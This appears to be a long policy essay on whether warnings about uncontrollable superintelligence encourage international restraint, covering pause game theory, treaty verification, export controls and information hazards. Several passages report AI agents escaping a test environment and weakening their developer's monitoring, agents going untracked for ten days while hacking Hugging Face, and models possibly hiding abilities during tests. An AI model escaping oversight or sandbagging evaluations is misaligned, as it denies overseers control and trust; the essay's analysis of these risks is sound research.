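South Korea and Taiwan both worked toward nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for protection. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, partly in return for security assurances that Russia later broke. Libya bought equipment on the black market but never got a working enrichment plant. It abandoned the effort in 2003, shortly after Western governments intercepted a shipload of parts. Argentina and Brazil, which had long been suspicious of each other, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect both countries' nuclear plants. Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which makes a new weapons programme a breach of international law.

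Fear of losing control of a bomb had little to do with these decisions. A bomb generally does what its owner wants, so the treaty requires most states to forgo something useful while allowing five to keep theirs, which many members resent. A ban on uncontrollable AI would need no such exception, because the technology would be as dangerous in American hands as in North Korean ones. If states believed that superintelligence couldn't be controlled, the norm against building it would therefore be stronger. They would also accept inspections more readily, since a state that sees no use for superintelligence loses less by proving that it isn't building it.

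The belief that advanced AI is hard to control helps less with security guarantees. The United States can protect South Korea from a North Korean bomb by threatening to retaliate, but no ally can protect a country from an AI that has escaped from someone else's laboratory. If the country instead fears a rival that keeps control of its AI, its protector might have to build a superintelligence to make the guarantee credible. Denying materials works whether or not the buyer thinks AI is hard to control, although a seller who fears losing control of AI has more reason to refuse the sale.

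### Assurance before punishment

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to threaten cheaters with enough punishment to cancel their gains, while in a stag hunt a state mainly needs evidence that its rival is holding back too. Katzke and Futerman give an example of a stag hunt in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too.

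*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that can be used to show how fear of a catastrophe replaces some of the policing. Two countries agree to pause AI development, but either may secretly resume. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement, 3.2 if it cheats and isn't caught in time, and 1 if it cheats and is caught in time, because an open race follows. With these invented payoffs, the chance of catching a cheat in time must be at least 32% to deter cheating. The payoff of 3.2 assumes that one secret project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Raising only that risk in Gan's formulas gives the following results.

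| Risk from one secret project | Value of cheating uncaught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 32% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 12% |
| 35% | 2.45 | None |

When the risk is above 34%, neither country wants to cheat if the other complies, so the game becomes a stag hunt. Inspection is still necessary, because a country that thought its rival had resumed would do better to resume too.

Inspectors also have to find a breach early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's model, the follower is six months behind the leader and makes most of its progress by learning from it. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it would have less and less left to copy. But both countries keep adding computer chips during the pause, so a secret project moves faster the later it starts, and one started after two years would need only 5.7 months to catch up.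 Monitoring must therefore become quicker and more expensive, and in the main example the agreement stops being worth its cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Two equally capable countries would have even less time.

The dates mean little, but any pause that lets chips pile up faces this problem. Fear also helps a pause last. If a secret project carries a 30% risk, the pause in Gan's example holds for the full 32 months the model covers, at the original monitoring cost.

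The terms for leaving an agreement matter for the same reason. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms as its closest precedent. That treaty let either side withdraw with six months' notice. After two years of Gan's pause, a country that gave notice and secretly resumed work the same day could catch up before the notice expired, so inspections would have to continue until the last day of the notice period.

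### What inspectors could find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides inspection into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and monitoring declared ones. New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the special memory those processors need.

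Finding hidden chips is the hardest part. Of about 20 million advanced AI chips in the world, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, by its unusually large cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single study, and all these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

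Such a site would be difficult to hide, however. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 chips could train a model under the sea, but that large training runs currently need constant hands-on repairs, which are extremely hard to do there. A disused mine would make repairs easier, but the builders would have to hide the construction.

Better algorithms will make it easier to hide a project. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in just over two years and 1,000 in just over four, far fewer than satellites can reliably find. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies this as a problem for inspectors looking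 for undeclared clusters.

### Could they tell a forbidden project from a permitted one?

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI look alike and both are spreading through the whole economy. An inspector who could tell them apart would also learn military and commercial secrets. States accepted nuclear inspectors because a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This might make an arms race less dangerous, but it does little about loss of control, since a civilian system could also escape.

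Katzke and Futerman draw on earlier work by Vaynman and Volpe and agree with them that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. They expect a superintelligence project to be an exception, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its output. States could protect most of their secrets by keeping military AI in other buildings. But they concede that distributed training or much better algorithms could make the project harder to recognise.

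Katzke and Futerman are probably right that other governments could locate such a project today. Their case that those governments could also recognise its purpose is less convincing. Companies train each new commercial model in the largest data centres they have, and each model is also a step toward the next. From outside, a training run for next year's chatbot looks like one intended to produce a much more advanced system. An agreement can deal with this either by checking the computation itself or by banning every large run, whatever its purpose.

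Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain how inspectors might check a computation without seeing it.

1. Both sides examine the hardware in a data centre and keep it under observation.
2. While the computers work, devices on the network record a short code for each piece of data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them.
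3. The inspected country later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard. The codes prove that it has brought the real data.
4. The other side runs its tests there, and only the verdict leaves the building.

Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but could after about five years of serious effort. They expect the network devices to be much quicker to introduce than new security features inside the chips, which the other side could not fully inspect. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a small demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran tests on one another's private data using features that some chips already have. Harack would not trust those features to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. The method also can't determine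 what the tests should look for, and a model might hide its abilities during the tests.

If this system worked, inspectors would learn only whether the other side had complied, which would answer much of Vaynman and Volpe's objection. But the system does not exist yet, so their pessimism is more accurate for now.

### A treaty that bans large runs

A draft treaty from MIRI avoids the question of purpose. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these main rules:

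- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs above 10²² need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- Members deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries outside the treaty. They answer violations first with diplomacy and sanctions, and then if necessary by disrupting the project.

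The limit on training is strict. Training R1, the model that made the Chinese company DeepSeek famous in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train another like R1 by the same methods.

The research ban is the most controversial part, but the treaty would not last long without it. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate, after five years a training run at the legal limit would match one that uses about 240 times as much computation today. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a ban. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the research. But monitoring those people will reveal less as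 AI systems do more of the research.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence. They argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger. That is plausible for leaders who also trusted the inspections, but the treaty would stop companies from building more capable general-purpose models as well as superintelligence. It would still allow specialised products such as self-driving cars.

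### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and, as Scher and colleagues quote the statement, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

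The statement puts the burden of proof on the builders, so people with different fears can support it. People who think control is permanently impossible would expect the ban never to end, while those who think the danger comes from haste can expect it to end when the research is done.

It leaves open what would count as a consensus. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad, though many of them also saw a real chance of catastrophe. Governments could therefore cite the same survey to support either resuming development or continuing the ban. It is also hard to prove, without building a superintelligence, that people can control one. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting their proposed treaty, including years of success in solving alignment problems and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

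Hidden sites, improving algorithms and the difficulty of inspection are good reasons to doubt that a moratorium could last for decades. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could last a few years, while the most capable systems still need enormous data centres.

Others think a moratorium would do harm. In her chapter of the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the long, uncertain period before AGI is the most dangerous, because states may misjudge each other's progress. A faster and more open race might be more stable. A moratorium would prolong that period, but good inspections would remove much of the uncertainty, so her objection is strongest against a ban that nobody can check.

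Another objection is that the treaty would give governments new powers to track researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence would hold unprecedented power. That danger arises only if someone can make a superintelligence obey, and they think developers are not on course to do so. Their better answer is the risk of extinction, but a reader who thinks that risk is very low will reasonably worry more about the surveillance.

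### What fear leaves to denial

Governments and companies can also withhold chips and models from actors who aren't afraid. By late 2026, they were doing so unevenly.

The United States has focused on restricting chips. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using such centres abroad to get around earlier controls. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the time between its major model releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to these centres. Chip controls seem able to delay a capable competitor but not stop it.

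Export controls gain time, but they also make it harder to provide the assurance that a future agreement would need. Scher and colleagues would use them against countries that refuse to join a treaty. The United States uses them against China, whose cooperation a treaty would need most, while saying that it intends to win the race. China can therefore reasonably see the controls as part of that race.

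Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft matters just as much. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to attack them. AI is making some attacks easier. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The simulation had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a well-guarded laboratory would be harder to enter. But a group without skilled hackers may soon be able to attempt thefts that once required a state.

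Security no longer matters once a developer publishes a model's weights. Harack and colleagues say that fully governing later changes to a model whose weights have spread widely is nearly impossible, because modifying a model takes little computing power. Companies in China, the United States and Europe all released open-weight models in the last months of 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after removing material on cyberattacks from its training. The Next Web reported that the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October, but AsiaOne reported that the draft exempted anything already public through open-source releases.

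The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. If that continues, a government that restricts chips and guards weights but permits open release will keep any given ability from terrorists and isolated regimes for only a few months. A sensible policy would be to test models for dangerous abilities before release and hold back the few that have them, since nobody can recall a model once it has been released. This would work only if the United States and China both did it.

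| Measure | Whom it can restrain | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections under a treaty | States that would hold back if rivals did | States that won't join; groups too small to find |
| Chip controls | Isolated regimes; to some extent China | Countries that make or can freely buy the chips; users of finished models |
| Security of weights | Thieves, including North Korea, and employees acting alone | The developer and its government |
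| Limits on open weights | Terrorists, cults and individuals | States and companies that can train their own models |

Denial therefore works best against the actors whom fear is least likely to restrain, such as a cult that wants a catastrophe or a dictator with nothing to lose. It doesn't work against a leading state that is confident it can control what it builds. The United States already has the chips, the models and the engineers, and no supplier can refuse it. It would stop only if its leaders' beliefs changed or they had an agreement they trusted.

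## Do warnings about uncontrollable AI discourage or attract?

People who warn about superintelligence usually claim both that it would be immensely powerful and that its builders could not control it. A defence minister who believes both claims has a reason to want nobody to build it. If she believes only the first, she has learned that a decisive weapon may be possible and that serious people abroad think so too.

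In the LessWrong formula, with victory worth 1, catastrophe worth −9 and a 5% chance of losing control, breaking a mutual pause was worth 0.5. If a warning triples the minister's estimate of the value of victory but leaves her estimate of the danger unchanged, breaking the pause is worth 2.4 to her, and she has a stronger reason to race.

The claim about power is probably easier to believe than the claim about danger. People can already see that each new model does more than the last and that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next. The danger is mostly in the future, and people tend to give too little weight to disasters they have not seen. Rendall and colleagues point out that disbelief in superintelligence also has an advantage, because leaders who dismiss it as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war over it.

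### Al-Qaeda and the bag of sugar

In a message dated 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, told its military chief, Muhammad Atef, that he had been reading about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern that anyone could make them from ordinary materials. The message was among the files on two computers that Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought in Kabul in late 2001. The seller said they came from Atef's office. Cullison published a translation of the message in the *Atlantic* in September 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces it from there.

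Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said, with considerable exaggeration, that the same amount of anthrax spread over Washington would kill half the population.

The message is good evidence that American warnings drew al-Qaeda's attention to these weapons, but weaker evidence that the warnings made the group want them. Osama bin Laden had already declared in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, traced the group's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground. These accounts are compatible, because a group that already wants to kill many people can learn from its enemies which method to try.

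Atef and Zawahiri started a biological weapons programme in May 1999, code-named "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed, who could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion of October 2001 forced the group to abandon it. There is no good evidence that al-Qaeda ever produced a usable biological weapon.

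Zawahiri was attracted by the claim that the weapons were easy to make, but it turned out to be wrong, at least for al-Qaeda. The group still got some use from its enemies' fear. In CTC Sentinel (2026), the journalist Peter Bergen recounts that bin Laden told a Pakistani interviewer in November 2001 that al-Qaeda held chemical and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. The nuclear claim, at least, was almost certainly a bluff.

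Cohen told viewers that anthrax was deadly and easy to hide, but did not say that it would harm its users. The case therefore shows that a warning can attract interest in a weapon by emphasizing its power, but not whether a warning about losing control would have deterred Zawahiri. For AI, it is a reason to be careful about claiming that anyone will soon be able to build or release something catastrophic.

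### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several ways true information can cause harm. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to an idea that is already public. Because an adversary has many ways of doing harm to choose from, public alarm about one of them shortens the search.

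Withholding warnings about uncontrollable AI is not a simple solution. Bostrom argues that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt will conclude that the idea is valuable.

Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, give an example of a ban that encouraged a weapons programme. When Western powers repudiated biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, Japan inferred that they thought the weapons useful and was encouraged to pursue its own. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons seems to have signalled to other states that they were not useful, perhaps because he gave up a working arsenal. A treaty against superintelligence would likewise be more convincing if the leading countries visibly stopped work than if they only declared the technology too dangerous for others.

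Secrecy can also make a danger seem greater than it is. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence for safety, which limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins.

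Lewis and colleagues recommend asking how much a piece of information would help people with bad intentions compared with everyone else. A few sophisticated adversaries probably know the obvious dangers already, but many unsophisticated ones may not. By this test, keeping quiet about superintelligence in general would achieve little, because every major government and AI company has heard of it. Withholding instructions for removing a model's safeguards would achieve more, because they could help a cult or a lone attacker who would not have worked them out.

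### Did warnings help to create the AI companies?

Some founders and funders of AI companies have said that writing about the dangers of superintelligence influenced them. Elon Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. That August, he recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In his blog posts of early 2015, Sam Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. Both men helped found OpenAI that December.

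In February 2023 Altman went further, writing on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". Altman said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a critic, so he was probably exaggerating, but he knew why OpenAI began. Anthropic has a similar connection through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took up the cause of AI safety after reading Yudkowsky and led the company's first large funding round in 2021.

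Hopeful writing attracted people too. Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he had formed his expectations about AGI around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's largely optimistic *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Google, Facebook and the Chinese company Baidu were hiring leading AI researchers before Bostrom's book appeared. The warnings probably brought some people and money into the field sooner, and they explain why several companies describe themselves as the careful one, but someone would probably be racing even without them.

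Musk and Altman said publicly that advanced AI might be impossible to contain, so they had understood the warning about its danger. But they also believed that somebody else would build it. A warning that convinces readers that advanced AI is both powerful and dangerous can still lead them to start building it themselves if it leaves them thinking that the technology is inevitable.

### Talk of a race

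Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race does harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes countries less willing to work together on safety. They also warned of the dangers of a real race and of one side winning it. They wanted researchers and governments to describe AI as a shared project instead. They based their argument about language on plausible mechanisms and did not measure its effects.

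Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh's later conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which they compare with earlier groups that had inside knowledge of a foreign threat and an interest in exaggerating it. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a government in an all-out race.

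Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the danger of losing control as an argument for racing. In June 2024 he urged the United States to compete fiercely, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that talk of a race could cause one, but this is hard to show, since governments that already intend to race will also talk about it. Visible achievements may matter more. The investor Kai-Fu Lee argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that China had its "Sputnik moment" when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the world's best players of the board game Go. In July 2017, two months after the last of those matches, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The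 timing fits Lee's account but does not prove it. Even if talk has only a modest effect, it could still do damage, because in a stag hunt a small loss of confidence can make a rival race.

### What frightening messages do to people

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of 127 papers covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who had received the message would be more favourable than one who had not about 58% of the time. The effect was roughly twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective about the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals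 backfired.

That last result is less reassuring for AI, for two reasons. A warning about uncontrollable AI may also lead readers to think that AI could give them power over others, whereas a warning about lung cancer doesn't make cigarettes seem like a source of power. The action recommended in such studies also usually protects the person who takes it, but a country that gives up superintelligence may still be exposed to superintelligence built by others.

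Experiments on messages about AI are newer and have mostly tested the general public. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 Americans and Britons, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative. The University of Zurich reports that talk of apocalypse did not distract people from present harms such as bias and disinformation, which some critics had feared it would.

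However, warning people about extinction seems to be a poor way to get them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme and that jobs and children were the strongest. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of any harm.

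Polls can give a different impression. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, respondents put extinction near the top of their reasons for not developing advanced AI. But the institute campaigns for a ban, and endorsing a reason on a list takes less conviction than acting on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people who attended a Harvard talk on the subject gave a median risk estimate of 70% afterwards. People who attend a talk about superintelligence are not typical, and a belief that strong is rare even among AI researchers.

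Public support for caution does not depend on convincing people that AI could cause extinction. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares seven countries, including the United States, China and India, and finds that people in all of them prefer safety to innovation. Support for regulation is highest in China, Britain and the United States, and it is stronger among people who see AI as a high risk. In an American poll for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for oversight also held up when the question was worded differently. The institute is an advocacy group, but it presented most options alongside the strongest objection to them.

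None of these studies tested the officials who would decide whether to race. They measured concern, willingness to act or support for regulation, not whether a warning made people want their own country to build superintelligence first. The most relevant evidence comes from American focus groups in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, the response one would hope for in a stag hunt.

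### Whose warnings carry weight?

Engagious ran two rounds of these focus groups in July and August 2026. The first script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, on the theory that people would trust the men who run the companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with an account of the break-in at Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and began to find the catastrophic risks plausible. The change of evidence probably explains much of the difference, though Engagious also altered other parts of the script, and focus groups are small.

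People have good reason to discount a company's warning, because the publicity can be useful to the company even if the danger isn't serious. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that loss of control is a serious danger. She thinks a company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were, and 60% of the time if it weren't. The warning should raise her estimate only to 27%. If she thinks a particular researcher would resign and give up valuable shares 30% of the time if the danger were serious, and 5% of the time otherwise, his resignation should raise her estimate from 20% to 60%. It should rise less if she remembers that a few of the industry's thousands of employees will resign even if the danger isn't serious.

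When a company warns that AI may be uncontrollable but keeps building it, its spending supports the claim that AI will be powerful, while its willingness to continue suggests that it expects to stay in control. Listeners may sensibly believe that AI will be powerful but doubt the warning about control.

In Washington, suspicion of the companies' motives extends to senior officials. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In Beijing, American companies are also distrusted as rivals, particularly those that lobby for tighter chip controls. Chinese scientists are better placed to persuade the leadership there. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has signed international statements on the catastrophic risks of AI, and President Xi wrote to him in June 2024 to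 praise his work. The letter does not show that Xi shares Yao's fears, but a warning from Yao is hard to dismiss as an American trick.

Real incidents avoid some of these doubts about motive, but they too can show both that AI is hard to control and that it is powerful. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had lost track of its agents for ten days and that such agents are formidable hackers. An intelligence agency might be more interested in the hacking ability. Anyone who cites the incident as a warning should therefore emphasize how long OpenAI took to notice.

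People lose trust when they discover that a warning was exaggerated. According to Bergen, the Bush administration's fear that Iraq might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists helped lead to a war that killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Iraq had no such weapons, and the discovery damaged Americans' trust in their government. Bergen finds today's warnings about AI and engineered viruses more credible because they come from industry leaders instead of politicians, though the conservatives in the first focus groups evidently disagreed.

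A smaller example from AI is GPT-2, the full version of which OpenAI initially withheld for fear of misuse. When OpenAI released it, the company said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The caution may have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew, but critics have cited the episode ever since as proof of hype.

Confident forecasts are the easiest to discredit. Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe within a year at 90%, another puts it at 10%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a year without a catastrophe, the listener should think there is only a 10% chance that the first expert was right. The same year barely discredits the second expert's warning, even though a 10% chance of catastrophe is a terrible risk.

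### Two wordings of the same warning

Suppose an adviser wants to discourage the defence minister from starting a crash programme. One possible wording is:

"Superintelligence will give unbeatable power to whoever builds it first, and it may escape and destroy us all."

Another is:

"Nobody has shown how to keep control of an AI far more capable than people. If we lost control of ours, we would suffer with everyone else, and being first would gain us nothing. We can lower the risk by agreeing with our rivals to hold back and checking that they do."

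The table applies the LessWrong formula to the minister's possible reactions, with catastrophe counted as a loss of 9 in every case. It assumes that the first wording triples her estimate of the prize, and that either wording raises her estimate of the danger from 5% to 20% if she accepts its warning about danger.

| The minister's reaction | Value of victory | Chance of losing control | Value of breaking a pause |
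|---|---|---|---|
| She hears no warning | 1 | 5% | +0.5 |
| First wording: she accepts only the power | 3 | 5% | +2.4 |
| First wording: she accepts all of it | 3 | 20% | +0.6 |
| Second wording: she doubts the danger | 1 | 5% | +0.5 |
| Second wording: she accepts all of it | 1 | 20% | −1.0 |

On these assumptions, the first wording makes her more inclined to race even if she believes all of it. The second restrains her if she believes it and does no harm if she doesn't. Nobody has measured how much either wording changes an official's estimates, so the numbers only illustrate why the emphasis could matter.

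The second wording also follows the research on fear appeals by giving the minister something to do, which matters because fear alone would not stop her from joining a race that had already begun. The adviser can admit that a superintelligence under human control would be powerful, and point out that this power is useful only to someone who can direct it. Denying the power would be a mistake, because she will hear about it from others and may then distrust the rest of the advice.

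The adviser can truthfully tell her that AI agents have already broken out of a test environment and weakened their developer's monitoring, and that experts disagree widely about how much worse this could get. The evidence doesn't support telling her that a superintelligence will certainly escape, or that control is impossible in principle. If she asks for a number, the adviser can give the 5% median from most of the AI Impacts questions. It will sound weak next to a prediction of doom, but a year without a disaster won't refute it.
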